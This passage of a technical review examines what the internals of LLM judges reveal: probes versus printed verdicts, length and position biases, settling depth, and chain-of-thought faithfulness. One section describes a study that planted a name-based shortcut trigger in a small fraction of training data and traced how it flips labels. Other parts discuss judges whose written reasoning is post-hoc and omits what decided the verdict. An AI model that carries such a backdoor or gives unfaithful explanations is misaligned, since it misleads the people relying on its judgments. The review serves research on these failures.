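Steering experiments support both explanations. A direction taken from grammar ratings raised Qwen2.5-7B's average rating on MultiNLI from 2.75 to 4.94, so the model seems to represent "good" in a similar way across these tasks. In Gemma-3-12B, random directions of the same length lowered ratings instead. But a direction taken from the yes/no version of the similarity task didn't raise similarity ratings, and in Qwen2.5-7B it lowered the average from 2.86 to 2.08. The researchers count this as evidence for separate formatters. It fits the other explanation at least as well, since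 a direction that meant the same thing in both formats should have raised the rating.

The transfer from ratings to labels changed only half of the answers on this task in Gemma-3-12B, the model that gave the contradictory verdicts. The shared-evaluation account is therefore plausible but unproved for the boy and the lake.

### Formatting starts early

Some formatter components come in earlier layers than evaluator components, although the names suggest that the judge finishes evaluating before it starts formatting. Gemma-3-12B has 48 layers, numbered 0 to 47, and its circuits for the grammar task contain 17 attention heads. The three shared heads are in the last three layers. The other 14 are each specific to one format, and some are as early as layer 6. Across the models, the circuits overlap mostly in the middle and late layers, but formatting begins well before that overlap ends.

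Within the MLPs, features that respond to numbers are active at layer 25 on every prompt. Other features, in layers 25, 26 and 47, tend to be active when the rating is low. So the model prepares to output a number over many layers and partly determines which number at the same time. This agrees with the finding that rating digits become readable in Themis at the same layer for every type of error.

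One head in the last layer also suppresses the rating format, which seems to help the model answer in the label format. Late suppression occurs in other tasks too, where it sometimes suppresses a correct answer. Here it suppresses an unsuitable kind of answer, which is part of following the prompt.

The exact boundaries of the circuits depend on the tracing method. Feldhus and colleagues traced ten MultiNLI pairs with ACDC, a slower method that tests connections one at a time. The resulting circuits shared only a few percent of their connections with the originals, though this was still more than chance, and their components overlapped more than their connections did. The evidence is therefore stronger for the circuits' broad location than for any particular list of heads.

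### Is the information lost in the layers or in the rounding?

If late layers do damage a good evaluation, ratings read from earlier layers should agree better with human raters than the final verdict does. Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found this for pointwise scoring in *Beyond the Surface*. Their method, LAGER, reads the scores of the rating tokens at every layer and combines them into one rating. According to Mukherjee and Sitaram's summary, the combined ratings correlated better with human scores than the usual output did on three datasets, and middle-to-upper layers did better than the last one. Because LAGER requires no training, the improvement can't come from extra labels. It is therefore the clearest evidence that the last layer can give worse ratings than the layers before it.

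Some information also disappears after the last layer, when the judge reduces its probabilities to one digit. A judge that gives 3 a probability of 0.51 and 4 a probability of 0.49 outputs 3, the same as a judge that is certain of 3, but the expected rating is 3.49 for the first judge and 3 for the second. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) studied expected ratings, the probability of "yes" when a model checks a response, and probes trained on activations at the rating position. These ratings improved on the ordinary output, and the probes helped specifically when the output probabilities were poorly calibrated.

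Feldhus and colleagues compared such readings on STS-B, Yelp and RewardBench in their five models, for a total of 15 comparisons. They measured each reading's rank correlation with human labels, which is 1 when the two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The expected rating did better than the single most likely digit in 14 of the 15 comparisons. A supervised probe on the internal activations beat the expected rating in only five, and a reading along one internal direction, found without human labels, beat it in two.

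For Gemma-3-27B on RewardBench, the correlation was 0.52 for the digit, 0.54 for the expected rating, 0.54 for the internal direction and 0.49 for the probe. In this case, at least, the last layer's probabilities contained as much usable information as the internal readings recovered. Researchers who compare a probe only with the printed digit can therefore attribute to the last layers a loss that occurs later, when the probabilities are reduced to one digit.

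In *Improving Preference Extraction in LLMs by Identifying Latent Knowledge through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) had earlier shown that linear probes can extract preferences between answers better than asking the model. The study covered four model families and six datasets. They trained some probes without labels, on the activations from contrasting prompts, so labels can't explain the whole advantage. But they controlled only for position, according to Mukherjee and Sitaram, so length or style could explain some of the advantage.

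### Small models as judges

Probes improve most on the model's output when the model is very small. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to assess solutions to mathematics and science problems. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, had scored each solution from 1 to 5 on five aspects, such as logic and fluency. Using equal numbers of solutions with each score, the study compared asking the small model for the scores with training a probe on its activations to predict them.

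Qwen3-1.7B reached an F1 of 15 percent when asked to score the logic of solutions to competition mathematics problems, while a probe of the model reached 59 percent. Guessing among five equally common scores would give about 20 percent. With only two categories, high and low quality, the figures were 51 and 84 percent. Li and colleagues conclude that judging takes less capacity than generating text, and that small models contain evaluations they can't express.

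The first part of the gap may have little to do with evaluation. Small models often do badly when asked to produce a rating in a set format, and a score below chance suggests that kind of formatting problem. Fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B on the same labels didn't help much. Its F1 score on the same five-way task was 18 percent, compared with 52 percent for a probe. This may be because a few hundred examples are too few to fine-tune a model well, though a simple probe can learn from them.

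The probes also show less about the last layers than the comparison suggests. Many of the best probes used activations averaged over all the prompt's tokens. Such an average can include information that attention never brings to the decision position, so the last layers may have had no chance to use or spoil it. Most of the best layers were in the middle of the network or later, but some were as early as layer 1 or 2.

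Another limit is that the labels are DeepSeek-V3's scores, so a probe that matches them reproduces another LLM judge's verdicts, including its mistakes. The probes also transferred poorly when Li and colleagues trained them on school mathematics and tested them on competition mathematics, or the reverse. With five scores, eight of the ten results were below 20 percent. With two categories, six of the ten were no better than the 45 percent that a classifier would get by always answering "low quality". Probes that had learned a general measure of quality should have transferred better between two sets of mathematics problems.

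### Summaries with expert ratings

Haldar and colleagues used expert ratings instead. They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B rate the 1,600 news summaries in the SummEval benchmark, then trained probes on the few dozen sparse features at layer 53 (a depth of about 0.85) that distinguished good summaries from bad ones. They tested the probes on 320 held-out summaries.

The measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

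| Criterion | Gemma's own rating | Gemma probe | Qwen's own rating | Qwen probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The probes agreed with the experts better than the models' ratings did in seven of the eight cases, although the differences for relevance are within the range that resampling the summaries could produce. In the eighth case, Gemma's rating of consistency agreed with the experts better than the probe did, even though the probe was trained on expert labels.

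Fluency shows how a judge can have useful information and still give ratings that disagree with experts. Alpha depends on the ratings themselves as well as their order. If experts give most summaries a 5 and a judge gives most of them a 3, alpha can be negative even if the judge tends to rank the summaries correctly. The judges' rubric asked for text without formatting problems, and every summary in SummEval is in lower case, so the judges may have deducted points from all of them. A probe trained on expert ratings can learn to rate summaries without that deduction.

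That would be an error in using the scale, and labels can correct it without the activations. Haldar and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on the judge's rating output, with the same expert labels. Agreement improved but remained below that of the probe on the activations. This comparison is fairer than most because both probes received the labels. It suggests that part of the gap came from how the judge used the scale, and part from information that a simple probe couldn't recover from the output.

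Two features of the study limit this conclusion. First, the training and test data could both include summaries of the same article, or by the same summarisation system, so a probe might identify a system by its style. The researchers think this is unlikely to explain the result, since simple statistics of the text predicted the ratings poorly. Second, layer 53 is close to the output, so the information had survived most of the network. If it was lost inside the model, that happened in the last ten or so layers.

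### Misleading pairs

The gap between activations and verdicts is largest on the misleading part of LLMBar. Mukherjee and Sitaram averaged the judges' verdicts over both orders of the answers and found them right 45.6 percent of the time. A probe on the residual stream was right 84.6 percent of the time, or 68.6 percent after the correction for surface features.

The corrected figure is the better estimate of how much information about quality the activations contain, because always choosing the shorter answer is right nearly as often as the uncorrected probe. A test on a subset balanced for length supports this estimate. A probe reached 68.4 percent there, compared with 48.2 percent for the order-averaged verdict. But these controls cover only the features that the researchers measured. Good answers could still differ from bad ones in another way, such as tone, that a probe can detect without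 assessing quality.

A second, simpler probe used only the logit lens readings, with one learned weight per layer, and reached 75.8 percent on the misleading pairs. An untrained average of the same readings did no better than the verdict, so the readings improved on the verdict only when the weights were learned from labels.

Suppose a hypothetical judge's reading at layer 20 mostly reflects length, while its reading at layer 35 reflects both length and quality. Both readings favour the longer answer, so both are wrong on misleading pairs. Subtracting the first from the second leaves the part that reflects quality. A probe trained on labels can learn this subtraction, even though no layer of the judge favoured the better answer on those pairs.

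In this case, the judge's activations contain information about quality, but that information has too little influence on the verdict compared with appearance. This failure differs from a badly used rating scale or a digit that hides a close call. Removing the last layers wouldn't help, because the verdict is already wrong when a lens can first read it. Removing the bias isn't enough either. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the direction that represents length from the judges' activations, the length bias disappeared, but agreement with human labels stayed the same.

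### When length predicts the gain

The gap is much smaller on most other benchmarks. Mukherjee and Sitaram compared the 50 judges on eight sets of pairs and measured how well length alone predicts the human label in each. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the judges. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF contain human preferences about helpfulness and safety, and Chatbot Arena contains users' votes.

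| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict, one order | Verdict, both orders | Lens probe | Residual-stream probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96 | 62.0 | 68.4 | 84.0 | 90.7 |
| LLMBar, misleading | 80 | 48.3 | 45.6 | 75.8 | 84.6 |
| RewardBench, easy | 77 | 69.0 | 81.5 | 86.8 | 87.9 |
| MT-Bench | 62 | 62.6 | 69.7 | 73.9 | 75.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 59 | 56.6 | 61.6 | 62.3 | 63.1 |
| JudgeBench | 52 | 51.6 | 54.5 | 54.0 | 54.8 |
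| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51 | 56.4 | 60.8 | 62.2 | 64.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 49 | 55.1 | 58.2 | 56.3 | 55.5 |

The lens probe gains more over the one-order verdict on benchmarks where length better predicts the label. The rank correlation across the eight benchmarks is 0.90, and a permutation test found that a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 1 time in 200. The relation also held when the researchers accounted for the judges' accuracy, when they left out any one benchmark, and when they used the length figures from one run to predict the gains in another. In their model of all 400 combinations of judge and benchmark, the gain is about 5 points larger for every 10-point increase in how accurately length predicts the label.

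A developer with a small labelled sample can measure how well length predicts the labels before deciding whether to train a probe. As a rule of thumb, Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest that a probe is worthwhile above about 75 percent. Below that, running the judge in both orders usually achieves most of the improvement without any training.

The correlation is weaker evidence about hidden judgments, because part of it would appear even if the judge had no hidden opinion about quality. Activations contain the length of the answers, so a probe trained on a benchmark where length predicts the label can use it. The better length predicts the label, the larger the gain. On RewardBench 2, the lens probe's lead over the verdict is among the largest, but after the correction for surface features, the remaining signal was only 8.6 points better than with shuffled labels. A stronger test would correlate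 how well length predicts the label with the gains that remain after this correction on all eight benchmarks.

JudgeBench is the most informative row on whether the last layers lose judgments, because its labels depend on which answer is correct, and an answer's length hardly predicts that. The residual-stream probe gained only 0.3 points over the order-averaged verdict, so there is no sign that the judges had the right answer and lost it in the last layers. On these hard questions, they either didn't work out which answer was right or stored the result in a form that a linear probe couldn't find with so few examples.

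### The disagreement over single answers

Mukherjee and Sitaram expected that when a judge scores one answer at a time, neither probes nor readings from the best middle layer would do better than the judge's own score, because there is no second answer whose length or position could sway the judge. This held on two sets of human ratings for Indian languages, Samiksha and Pariksha, with 80 rated answers each.

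This is weak support for their explanation, because the judges' scores had almost no relation to the human ones. Their average correlation with human scores was −0.006 on Samiksha and 0.013 on Pariksha, and the probes averaged 0.017 and −0.053. If the output had already expressed everything the judge had worked out about quality, both the scores and the probes should have agreed somewhat with people, and neither did. The judges may have been unable to assess these answers, or 80 ratings may have been too few to train a probe. Length can also affect the rating of a single answer, so rating answers one at a time doesn't rule out surface bias, although the prediction assumes it does.

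LAGER, by contrast, reports better agreement from earlier layers in the same kind of scoring. Mukherjee and Sitaram reconcile the results by proposing that reading the activations helps whenever the error enters at the judge's output stage. Such errors include a surface cue that outweighs quality and badly calibrated rating probabilities. On this account, LAGER could have corrected the calibration error on datasets where no surface cue outweighed quality.

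The SummEval results fit this proposal. They come from single summaries, and simple text statistics explain little of the experts' ratings. Retraining the judge's own output closed part of the gap, as expected if poor calibration caused some of it. The results also show that the format doesn't determine whether activations help.

The proposal fits LLMBar less well. If "output stage" means the last layers, combining readings from all layers should help most where the gap is largest, but it didn't help at all on LLMBar. The proposal works for LLMBar only if the output stage includes every step that determines whether information about quality influences the verdict, and much of that happens before the last layers. Defined that broadly, the proposal could explain almost any result after the fact. The length measure gives it one prediction that can fail. Calibration would need a similar measure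 that researchers can take before they read the activations.

Both studies used the rubric benchmark BiGGen-Bench, so a direct comparison is possible. Researchers could give the same judges the same answers and compare the printed score, the expected rating, LAGER's combination and a trained probe. If the expected rating did as well as LAGER, the loss would come from rounding. If LAGER did better, the last layers would be making the evaluation worse. If only the probe did better, the labels would be the most likely reason.

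### What happens when the judge gets the labels too

Mukherjee and Sitaram also fine-tuned four judges on the same 256 human labels they used to train the probes. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. On the misleading LLMBar pairs, the original verdicts were right 43.7 percent of the time, the probes 77.4 percent and the fine-tuned judges 88.1 percent. So a judge can give better verdicts once training changes what influences its output. On JudgeBench, neither method improved on the original verdicts.

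Training a probe can be a better use of labels than fine-tuning the judge. With 3,349 labels, a probe on Mistral-Small-24B was right on 75.3 percent of a mixed test set, compared with 70.0 percent for the original judge and 65.9 percent for the judge after all its weights were retrained. Most of the drop in accuracy from retraining was on safety questions. The researchers used default settings, and better tuning might have improved the result. A probe also leaves the judge unchanged.

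The labels also need to come from the same benchmark, though it matters less whether they come from the same judge. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a probe on 49 judges and applied it to a fiftieth, without using that judge's labels. Agreement with people rose 7.7 points on LLMBar, fell slightly on JudgeBench and fell 3.1 points on RewardBench 2. Moving a probe between benchmarks was much worse. A probe trained on LLMBar and applied to RewardBench 2 lost 29 points. Even probes trained on seven benchmarks and applied directly to the eighth beat the verdict only one time in eight. If the judges had a single hidden verdict about quality, a probe that found it on one benchmark should have worked on the others.

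## Does an early verdict mean that the judge skimmed the response?

An early verdict doesn't prove that the judge skimmed the response. Settling early leaves fewer layers for careful checking, but a judge can also settle early because the comparison is easy. A late verdict can still rest on a surface cue. The best evidence that late settling reflects effort comes from long mathematical reasoning and may not apply to a single verdict token.

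### How far can a judge get in a few layers?

An early verdict can draw on the whole response, but only after limited processing. At every layer, attention at the decision position can reach every token of both answers, so a verdict fixed at layer 5 can depend on the last word of a thousand-word answer. The limit is that attention at layer 5 works with token vectors that only the first four layers have processed.

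Checking the "96" in the cube example takes several steps, each of which depends on the one before. Attention has to bring the side length and the words "surface area" together at one position. The model then has to compute 6 × 4² and compare the result with answer A, and attention has to carry the outcome to the decision position. These steps can't all happen in the same layer. An answer's length is available sooner, since attention can use token positions from the first layer.

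The order of the text also limits where the judge can compare the answers. A token's vectors can depend only on the text up to that token, so the vectors at answer A's tokens contain nothing about answer B, which comes later. The judge has to make the comparison at B's tokens or after them, using whatever features of A it has computed by then.

Some of the knowledge that a check requires may also arrive too late to affect an early verdict. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier research that locates a model's stored facts in its middle MLPs. In the Llama models that judged summaries and search results, attention carried the evidence to the decision position at about half depth. A verdict fixed at a depth of 0.2 couldn't have depended on those facts or that evidence. But perhaps few verdicts are fixed that early, since patching usually starts to work at a depth of about 0.58.

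The argument also assumes that the later layers make no difference, which a settling depth doesn't establish. Suppose a judge's reading favours A from layer 10 onwards, and layers 20 to 30 check the arithmetic. A's number is correct, so the reading stays at A, and the last-change rule gives a settling depth of layer 10. If answer A had been "69", the same check would have changed the reading to B, so the verdict depended on the check.

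### Evidence that late settling marks effort

Chen and colleagues assume that a token takes more effort if the model keeps revising its prediction into the deeper layers. Their deep-thinking ratio is the share of a response's tokens that settle in the last 15 percent of layers. In an example from GPT-OSS-120B, words such as "and" and "is" often settled at shallow layers, while tokens after "+" or "=" settled at deeper ones.

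The researchers tested eight model variants on three mathematics competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025) and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Six of the variants were GPT-OSS models, in two sizes and at three levels of reasoning effort. Each model answered every question 25 times. For each model and benchmark, they sorted the responses by ratio into five bins and correlated the ratio with the average accuracy in each bin.

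| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low | 0.840 | 0.930 | 0.305 | 0.976 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium | 0.715 | 0.862 | 0.941 | 0.795 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high | 0.905 | 0.796 | 0.972 | 0.845 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low | 0.730 | 0.373 | 0.689 | 0.935 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | −0.192 | 0.161 | 0.247 | 0.718 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high | 0.824 | 0.610 | 0.932 | 0.962 |
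| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 0.430 | 0.974 | 0.902 | 0.885 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | −0.657 | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.828 |

The deep-thinking ratio had an average correlation of 0.687, compared with 0.605 for self-certainty, the best confidence measure. Self-certainty measures how far the model's output probabilities are from being equal for all tokens. The deep-thinking ratio had the higher correlation in 20 of the 32 cases.

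Both negative correlations are on AIME 2024. The larger one is −0.657, for Qwen3-30B-Thinking. All four confidence measures also correlated negatively with accuracy in that case, so the failure wasn't specific to the deep-thinking ratio.

The ratio also helped to choose among responses to the same question. Chen and colleagues generated 48 responses per question, kept the half with the highest ratios over their first 50 tokens, and took the majority answer. With GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, this method answered 94.7 percent of AIME 2025 questions correctly, compared with 92.7 percent for a vote among all 48 responses and 87.3 percent when the half was chosen by self-certainty. Across two models and four benchmarks, the method matched the full vote or beat it by up to 3.4 points, with about half the computation.

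### Weaknesses of the deep-thinking ratio

A correlation across five bin averages can be high even if the ratio hardly predicts whether a single response is correct. Suppose accuracy rises evenly from 58 percent in the lowest bin to 62 percent in the highest. The correlation across the bins is 1, but across individual responses it is about 0.03, because almost all the variation in correctness is within the bins.

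Chance can also produce a high correlation when there are only five points. A correlation would have to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, and 12 of the 32 do. Chen and colleagues averaged their results over 30 random seeds, which makes the figures more stable but doesn't add questions. AIME has 30 questions a year, so the two-point gain from voting on AIME 2025 is less than one question.

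Response length may explain part of the result. Shorter responses tended to be more accurate in 29 of the 32 cases, with an average correlation of 0.594. The ratio is the share of tokens that are deep-thinking, so routine text in a long response lowers it. In an example from Chen and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B answered the same geometry question once correctly and once wrongly. The correct response had 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0 percent, while the wrong one had 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9 percent. The correct response therefore had about 700 deep-thinking tokens and the wrong one about 3,900. If each such token marks effort, the wrong answer took more than five times as much effort.

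Question difficulty could have a similar effect. If the bins mixed responses to different questions, as the description suggests, the low-ratio bins may have contained more responses to hard questions. Choosing among responses to the same question avoids this problem. But the first 50 tokens of a response often mostly restate the question, so a high ratio there might reflect writing style more than effort spent on the solution.

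The mix of tokens is another possible confound. A response with more equations and less prose will tend to have a higher ratio, even if the model processes each kind of token in the same way. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization*, show how this can mislead. They disturbed the early or the late layers of several models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting the token three places ahead. At first, early layers seemed to matter more for school mathematics solutions than for encyclopedia articles.

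In Qwen2.5-7B, this apparent effect was 0.025 overall, but it was 0.518 for blank spaces and negative for every other type of token. Disturbing the late layers made the model predict a space at most positions in the mathematics solutions. These contain many spaces, so its score there improved. When Li and colleagues left out the spaces, the overall effect became −0.025. They didn't test the deep-thinking ratio, but it also averages over all kinds of tokens.

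The kinds of tokens that need the most depth can also change with the text. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) measured how soon each token could stop in models that apply the same layers repeatedly. Spaces stopped first in both of its experiments. Numerals needed the most depth in simple stories, and words needed the most in educational web pages. In ordinary models, Hu found that the share of parameters above the average settling layer varied by a factor of up to 1.8 between prompts about metallic glasses, machine learning and films.

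The result also depends on how researchers measure the distance between a layer's prediction and the final one. For GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort on AIME 2025, replacing Jensen–Shannon divergence with KL divergence changed the correlation from 0.869 to −0.698. Chen and colleagues plausibly attribute this to numerical instability in KL divergence. A third measure, which compares the activations directly, gave a correlation of 0.633 on AIME 2025 but only 0.172 on HMMT 2025.

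The relation between the ratio and accuracy reverses across levels of reasoning effort. When Chen and colleagues instructed GPT-OSS-120B to reason more, its accuracy rose and its ratio fell. They suggest that the model then spreads its computation over more tokens and needs less depth for each. A low ratio can therefore accompany more total work. They warn that the ratio may not be comparable between models or settings, and that tokens that settle early aren't necessarily worse.

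No one seems to have replicated the study independently. A result that appears to contradict it comes from Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *When Shallow Wins*. Using Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 school mathematics problems, they found a correlation of only 0.03 between "reasoning depth" and correctness. But their depth score doesn't measure settling. It combines three quantities:

- the share of layers where the size of the activations is above the median
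- the share of layers where that size changes most, with the cut-off at the top quarter
- how much the size varies across layers

The first is about half and the second about a quarter, whatever the model does. More than 90 percent of the scores fell within 0.01 of one another. A score that hardly varies can't predict much, so this result is weak evidence against the deep-thinking ratio.

### From thousands of tokens to one verdict

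Even if the ratio measures effort in mathematical reasoning, a judge that replies with one letter produces only one token to measure, so the quirks of individual words can't average out as they largely do over thousands of tokens. The ratio for a single token can only be 0 or 1. It might be 1 for most verdicts, because the median lens decoding depth in pairwise judges was 0.91, past the 0.85 cut-off, although the two figures come from different rules.

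The useful signal may also be more in the reasoning than in the answer. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) predicts correctness from how activations change across layers and tokens. Using only the reasoning tokens worked about as well as using the whole response. The gap between reasoning tokens and answer tokens was narrower on questions outside science and mathematics, where the reasoning was shorter. This measure differs from the deep-thinking ratio, but the result is a reason not to assume that a signal from a long solution will also be present in its last token.

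A token can settle early because the model worked out the answer earlier in its output. In the GPT-OSS-120B example, after the model first wrote the answer "13", that answer gradually appeared at earlier layers. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) argues that if a judge explains its choice before giving its verdict, the verdict token may only copy a decision already made in the explanation.

### Four explanations of an early verdict

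An early verdict has at least four possible explanations, and only some of them involve skimming.

A judge may need only a few layers for an easy comparison, such as one where an answer is in the wrong language. This fits how Chen and colleagues describe their findings to general readers, with easy words settling early and difficult ones later.

A surface cue such as length may decide the verdict. This is skimming as the hypothesis describes it.

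A default preference for one label, like Pythia-6.9B's for "positive", may decide the verdict before the response has any effect. This also counts as skimming, but the verdict would depend on that preference rather than on any feature of the response.

An early verdict may appear only because the lens favours one letter on every prompt, and the judge may not compare the answers until later layers.

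Researchers can separate these explanations by changing the answers and running the judge again. The table assumes that only one explanation applies and uses length as the surface cue. In the second test, researchers replace each answer with meaningless text of the same length. In the third, they change one decisive fact without changing the token count, for instance by replacing "96" with "69".

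| Explanation | Swap the two answers | Replace both with filler | Change one decisive fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy comparison | Same answer wins, letter changes | Preference disappears | Preference weakens or reverses |
| Length | Same answer wins, letter changes | Longer text still wins | No change |
| Default label | Letter stays the same | Letter stays the same | No change |
| Lens artefact | Early reading stays the same, final verdict can change | Early reading stays the same, final verdict can change | Early reading stays the same, final verdict can change |

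No single test is enough. Swapping the answers doesn't distinguish an easy comparison from a preference for length, because in both cases the verdict follows the answer to its new position. Changing a fact doesn't distinguish a preference for length from a default label. Filler can bring out a default that the judge doesn't normally rely on, so the filler result needs to agree with the other two.

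The changed fact has to be the one that makes the comparison easy. If answer B is in the wrong language, correcting a number in it may not change even a careful judge's verdict. Researchers should also record the verdict margin, since a changed fact can weaken a preference without reversing it.

If changing the fact alters the final verdict but not the early reading, either the early reading was an artefact of the lens or later layers checked an early preference. To help tell these apart, researchers can use patching, copying the early vector into a run where the judge reaches the opposite verdict. If the copied vector shifts that verdict towards the one from its original run, it contains something that influences the choice, which an artefact should not do.

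In earlier studies of judges, researchers swapped answers and planted errors, but they don't seem to have sorted the results by settling depth. They would need to do that to find out whether early verdicts depend less on content than late ones.

### Do judges use the content or the cues?

Without that comparison, the available evidence concerns judges in general, and it suggests that they use both content and surface cues.

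The two items in each of Feldhus and colleagues' matched pairs had the same number of tokens, so length can't explain why their expected ratings differed. Other cues could, especially in restaurant or shop reviews, where a single positive word may raise the rating. The factual errors planted in news summaries are a stricter test. Themis and Prometheus reacted clearly to at least half of them but largely missed the rest.

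A judge that always chose the longer answer would be right on only about 20 percent of the misleading pairs in LLMBar. The 50 judges that Mukherjee and Sitaram tested averaged 46 percent, so something other than length must have influenced many of their verdicts, possibly another surface cue. The median judge was right on 89 percent of the easy pairs, but 72 percent of the judges did worse than guessing on the misleading ones, so appearance often influenced verdicts more than quality did when the two conflicted.

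The same study shows more directly that surface cues affect verdicts. Switching off the attention heads most involved in position bias reduced that bias by 33 to 54 percent, whereas switching off random heads reduced it by about 3 percent. Switching off heads selected on one benchmark also reduced the bias by 51 percent on others, so these heads aren't specific to one set of questions. Removing the direction that represents length also removed the length bias, and pushing activations along the bias directions flipped about 67 percent of verdicts.

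These interventions don't show how often a cue decides an ordinary verdict, or whether it does so more often when the verdict settles early.

### A shortcut that acts in the last layers

A late verdict can also depend on a surface cue. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2, a small 12-layer model, to label film reviews "A" for negative or "B" for positive. They added a shortcut to about 0.3 percent of the training reviews by putting one actor's name in positive reviews and another's in negative ones.

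The model learned to rely on the actors' names. It correctly classified 84 percent of positive test reviews with the original actor's name, but only 54 percent when the researchers inserted the name it had learned to associate with negative reviews. Inserting the name it associated with positive reviews lowered its accuracy on negative reviews from 70 to 33 percent.

Eshuijs and colleagues used patching to trace how the name affected the label. The first layer's MLP added information at the name's position, and attention heads in the last two layers carried it to the position where the model predicts the label. The most important head was in the last layer. Copying the activations along this route from a review with the "negative" name into one with a random name reproduced 57 percent of the drop in accuracy on positive reviews. Switching off the responsible heads reduced the average loss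 from misleading names from 30 points to 6.

The study calls these decisions premature because the model associates a name with a label before it has processed the whole review. The decision comes early in the text, but the name changes the prediction near the end of the layer stack, at a depth above 0.9. A researcher who took late settling as a sign of care could therefore mistake a label that depended on one actor's name for a careful judgment.

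Eshuijs and colleagues studied GPT-2, which is far smaller than current judges, and planted the shortcut themselves. Feldhus and colleagues cite the study as evidence that models use shortcuts such as response length, but it tested only actors' names. Eshuijs and colleagues say models may process other shortcuts differently.

There is some evidence that surface cues also work through later layers in LLM judges. Mukherjee and Sitaram estimate that 82 percent of the biased effect they studied is indirect, working through later components. A judge could therefore register an answer's length in its first few layers and settle on a verdict only much later, with length still the deciding factor.

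## Has a judge that writes out its reasoning already decided?

A probe can sometimes predict a model's final answer from its activations before the model writes any reasoning, but contrary reasoning can often overturn even an answer that the probe predicts almost perfectly. The evidence on judges is more limited. Their explanations can leave out something that influenced the verdict, and making them list the evidence first corrects some bad verdicts but introduces others.

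### What writing adds to the layers

A judge that writes out its reasoning can reuse its own results, because each token it writes passes back through all the layers. In the cube example, once the judge has written "6 × 16 = 96", it can use that result from layer 1 onwards, even if it computed 96 in a late layer.

The verdict can also be nearly certain by the time the judge finishes its explanation. *Cherry-pick Override* tested judges that check factual claims against a set of evidence. They write their reasoning first, then answer that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts or is insufficient. In 279 responses from gpt-oss-120b, the chosen verdict had a median probability of 1.000 and never less than 0.99998. On 57 claims labeled "conflicting", the judge answered that the evidence supported or refuted the claim, and "conflicting" was never among the twenty most likely tokens.

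Researchers can look for an early decision in the text itself. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts a model as committing early if it takes a side in the first third of its analysis, before giving both parties balanced consideration. Gemini 2.5 Flash applied this definition to about 9,800 reasoning traces. But a text can look balanced even if the outcome was fixed before the first word, and checking for that requires access to the model's activations.

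### Predicting the answer before the first word

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied five instruction-tuned models: Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. They used four tasks with two possible answers each:

- Anachronisms asks whether a sentence contains something from the wrong period, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima.
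- Social chemistry asks whether an action is acceptable.
- Sports understanding asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible.
- Logical deduction asks whether a statement about the order of some objects follows from the premises.

The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the residual stream at the final colon, before the model had written anything. From 500 training questions per task, they computed a direction at each layer:

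w(ℓ) = (mean of h(ℓ) where the model later answered "yes") − (mean of h(ℓ) where it later answered "no")

They then scored 500 other questions by how closely each question's vector pointed along w(ℓ). They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a random question the model later answers "yes" scores higher than a random one it answers "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The order of the two options varied at random, so the probe couldn't succeed by predicting a letter.

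The table gives averages over the five models, using the best layer for each. The last two columns show how often the answer changed when the researchers removed the reasoning or replaced it with misleading reasoning.

| Task | AUC before reasoning | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed, reasoning removed | Changed, misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.996 | 78% | 80% | 7% | 68% |
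| Social chemistry | 0.996 | 86% | 86% | 1% | 18% |
| Sports understanding | 0.910 | 72% | 82% | 24% | 36% |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 69% | 78% | 6% | 32% |

The probe predicted the answer nearly perfectly on the two tasks where writing out the reasoning hardly improved accuracy. On logical deduction, where accuracy rose by about 10 points, the answer was much harder to predict. This suggests that the models work out more of the answer while writing when the task requires it. But reasoning helped almost as much on the sports questions, where the probe's AUC was still 0.91, so the relation is loose.

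The probe may be detecting a property of the question rather than a decision. A model that registers the iPhone as out of place will nearly always call the sentence anachronistic. When Cox and colleagues applied the output step to the probe directions, they found general concepts such as "impossible" among the top tokens, although most of the tokens for the smallest Gemma model were unrelated fragments. They count such a concept as a "pre-committed answer" if it is enough to determine the model's answer. By that standard, a judge that usually prefers the longer answer would be pre-committed as soon as it registered the lengths.

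### Steering the answer

To test whether the direction affects the answer, the researchers added it to the residual stream at every token the model wrote:

h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ) + α w(ℓ)

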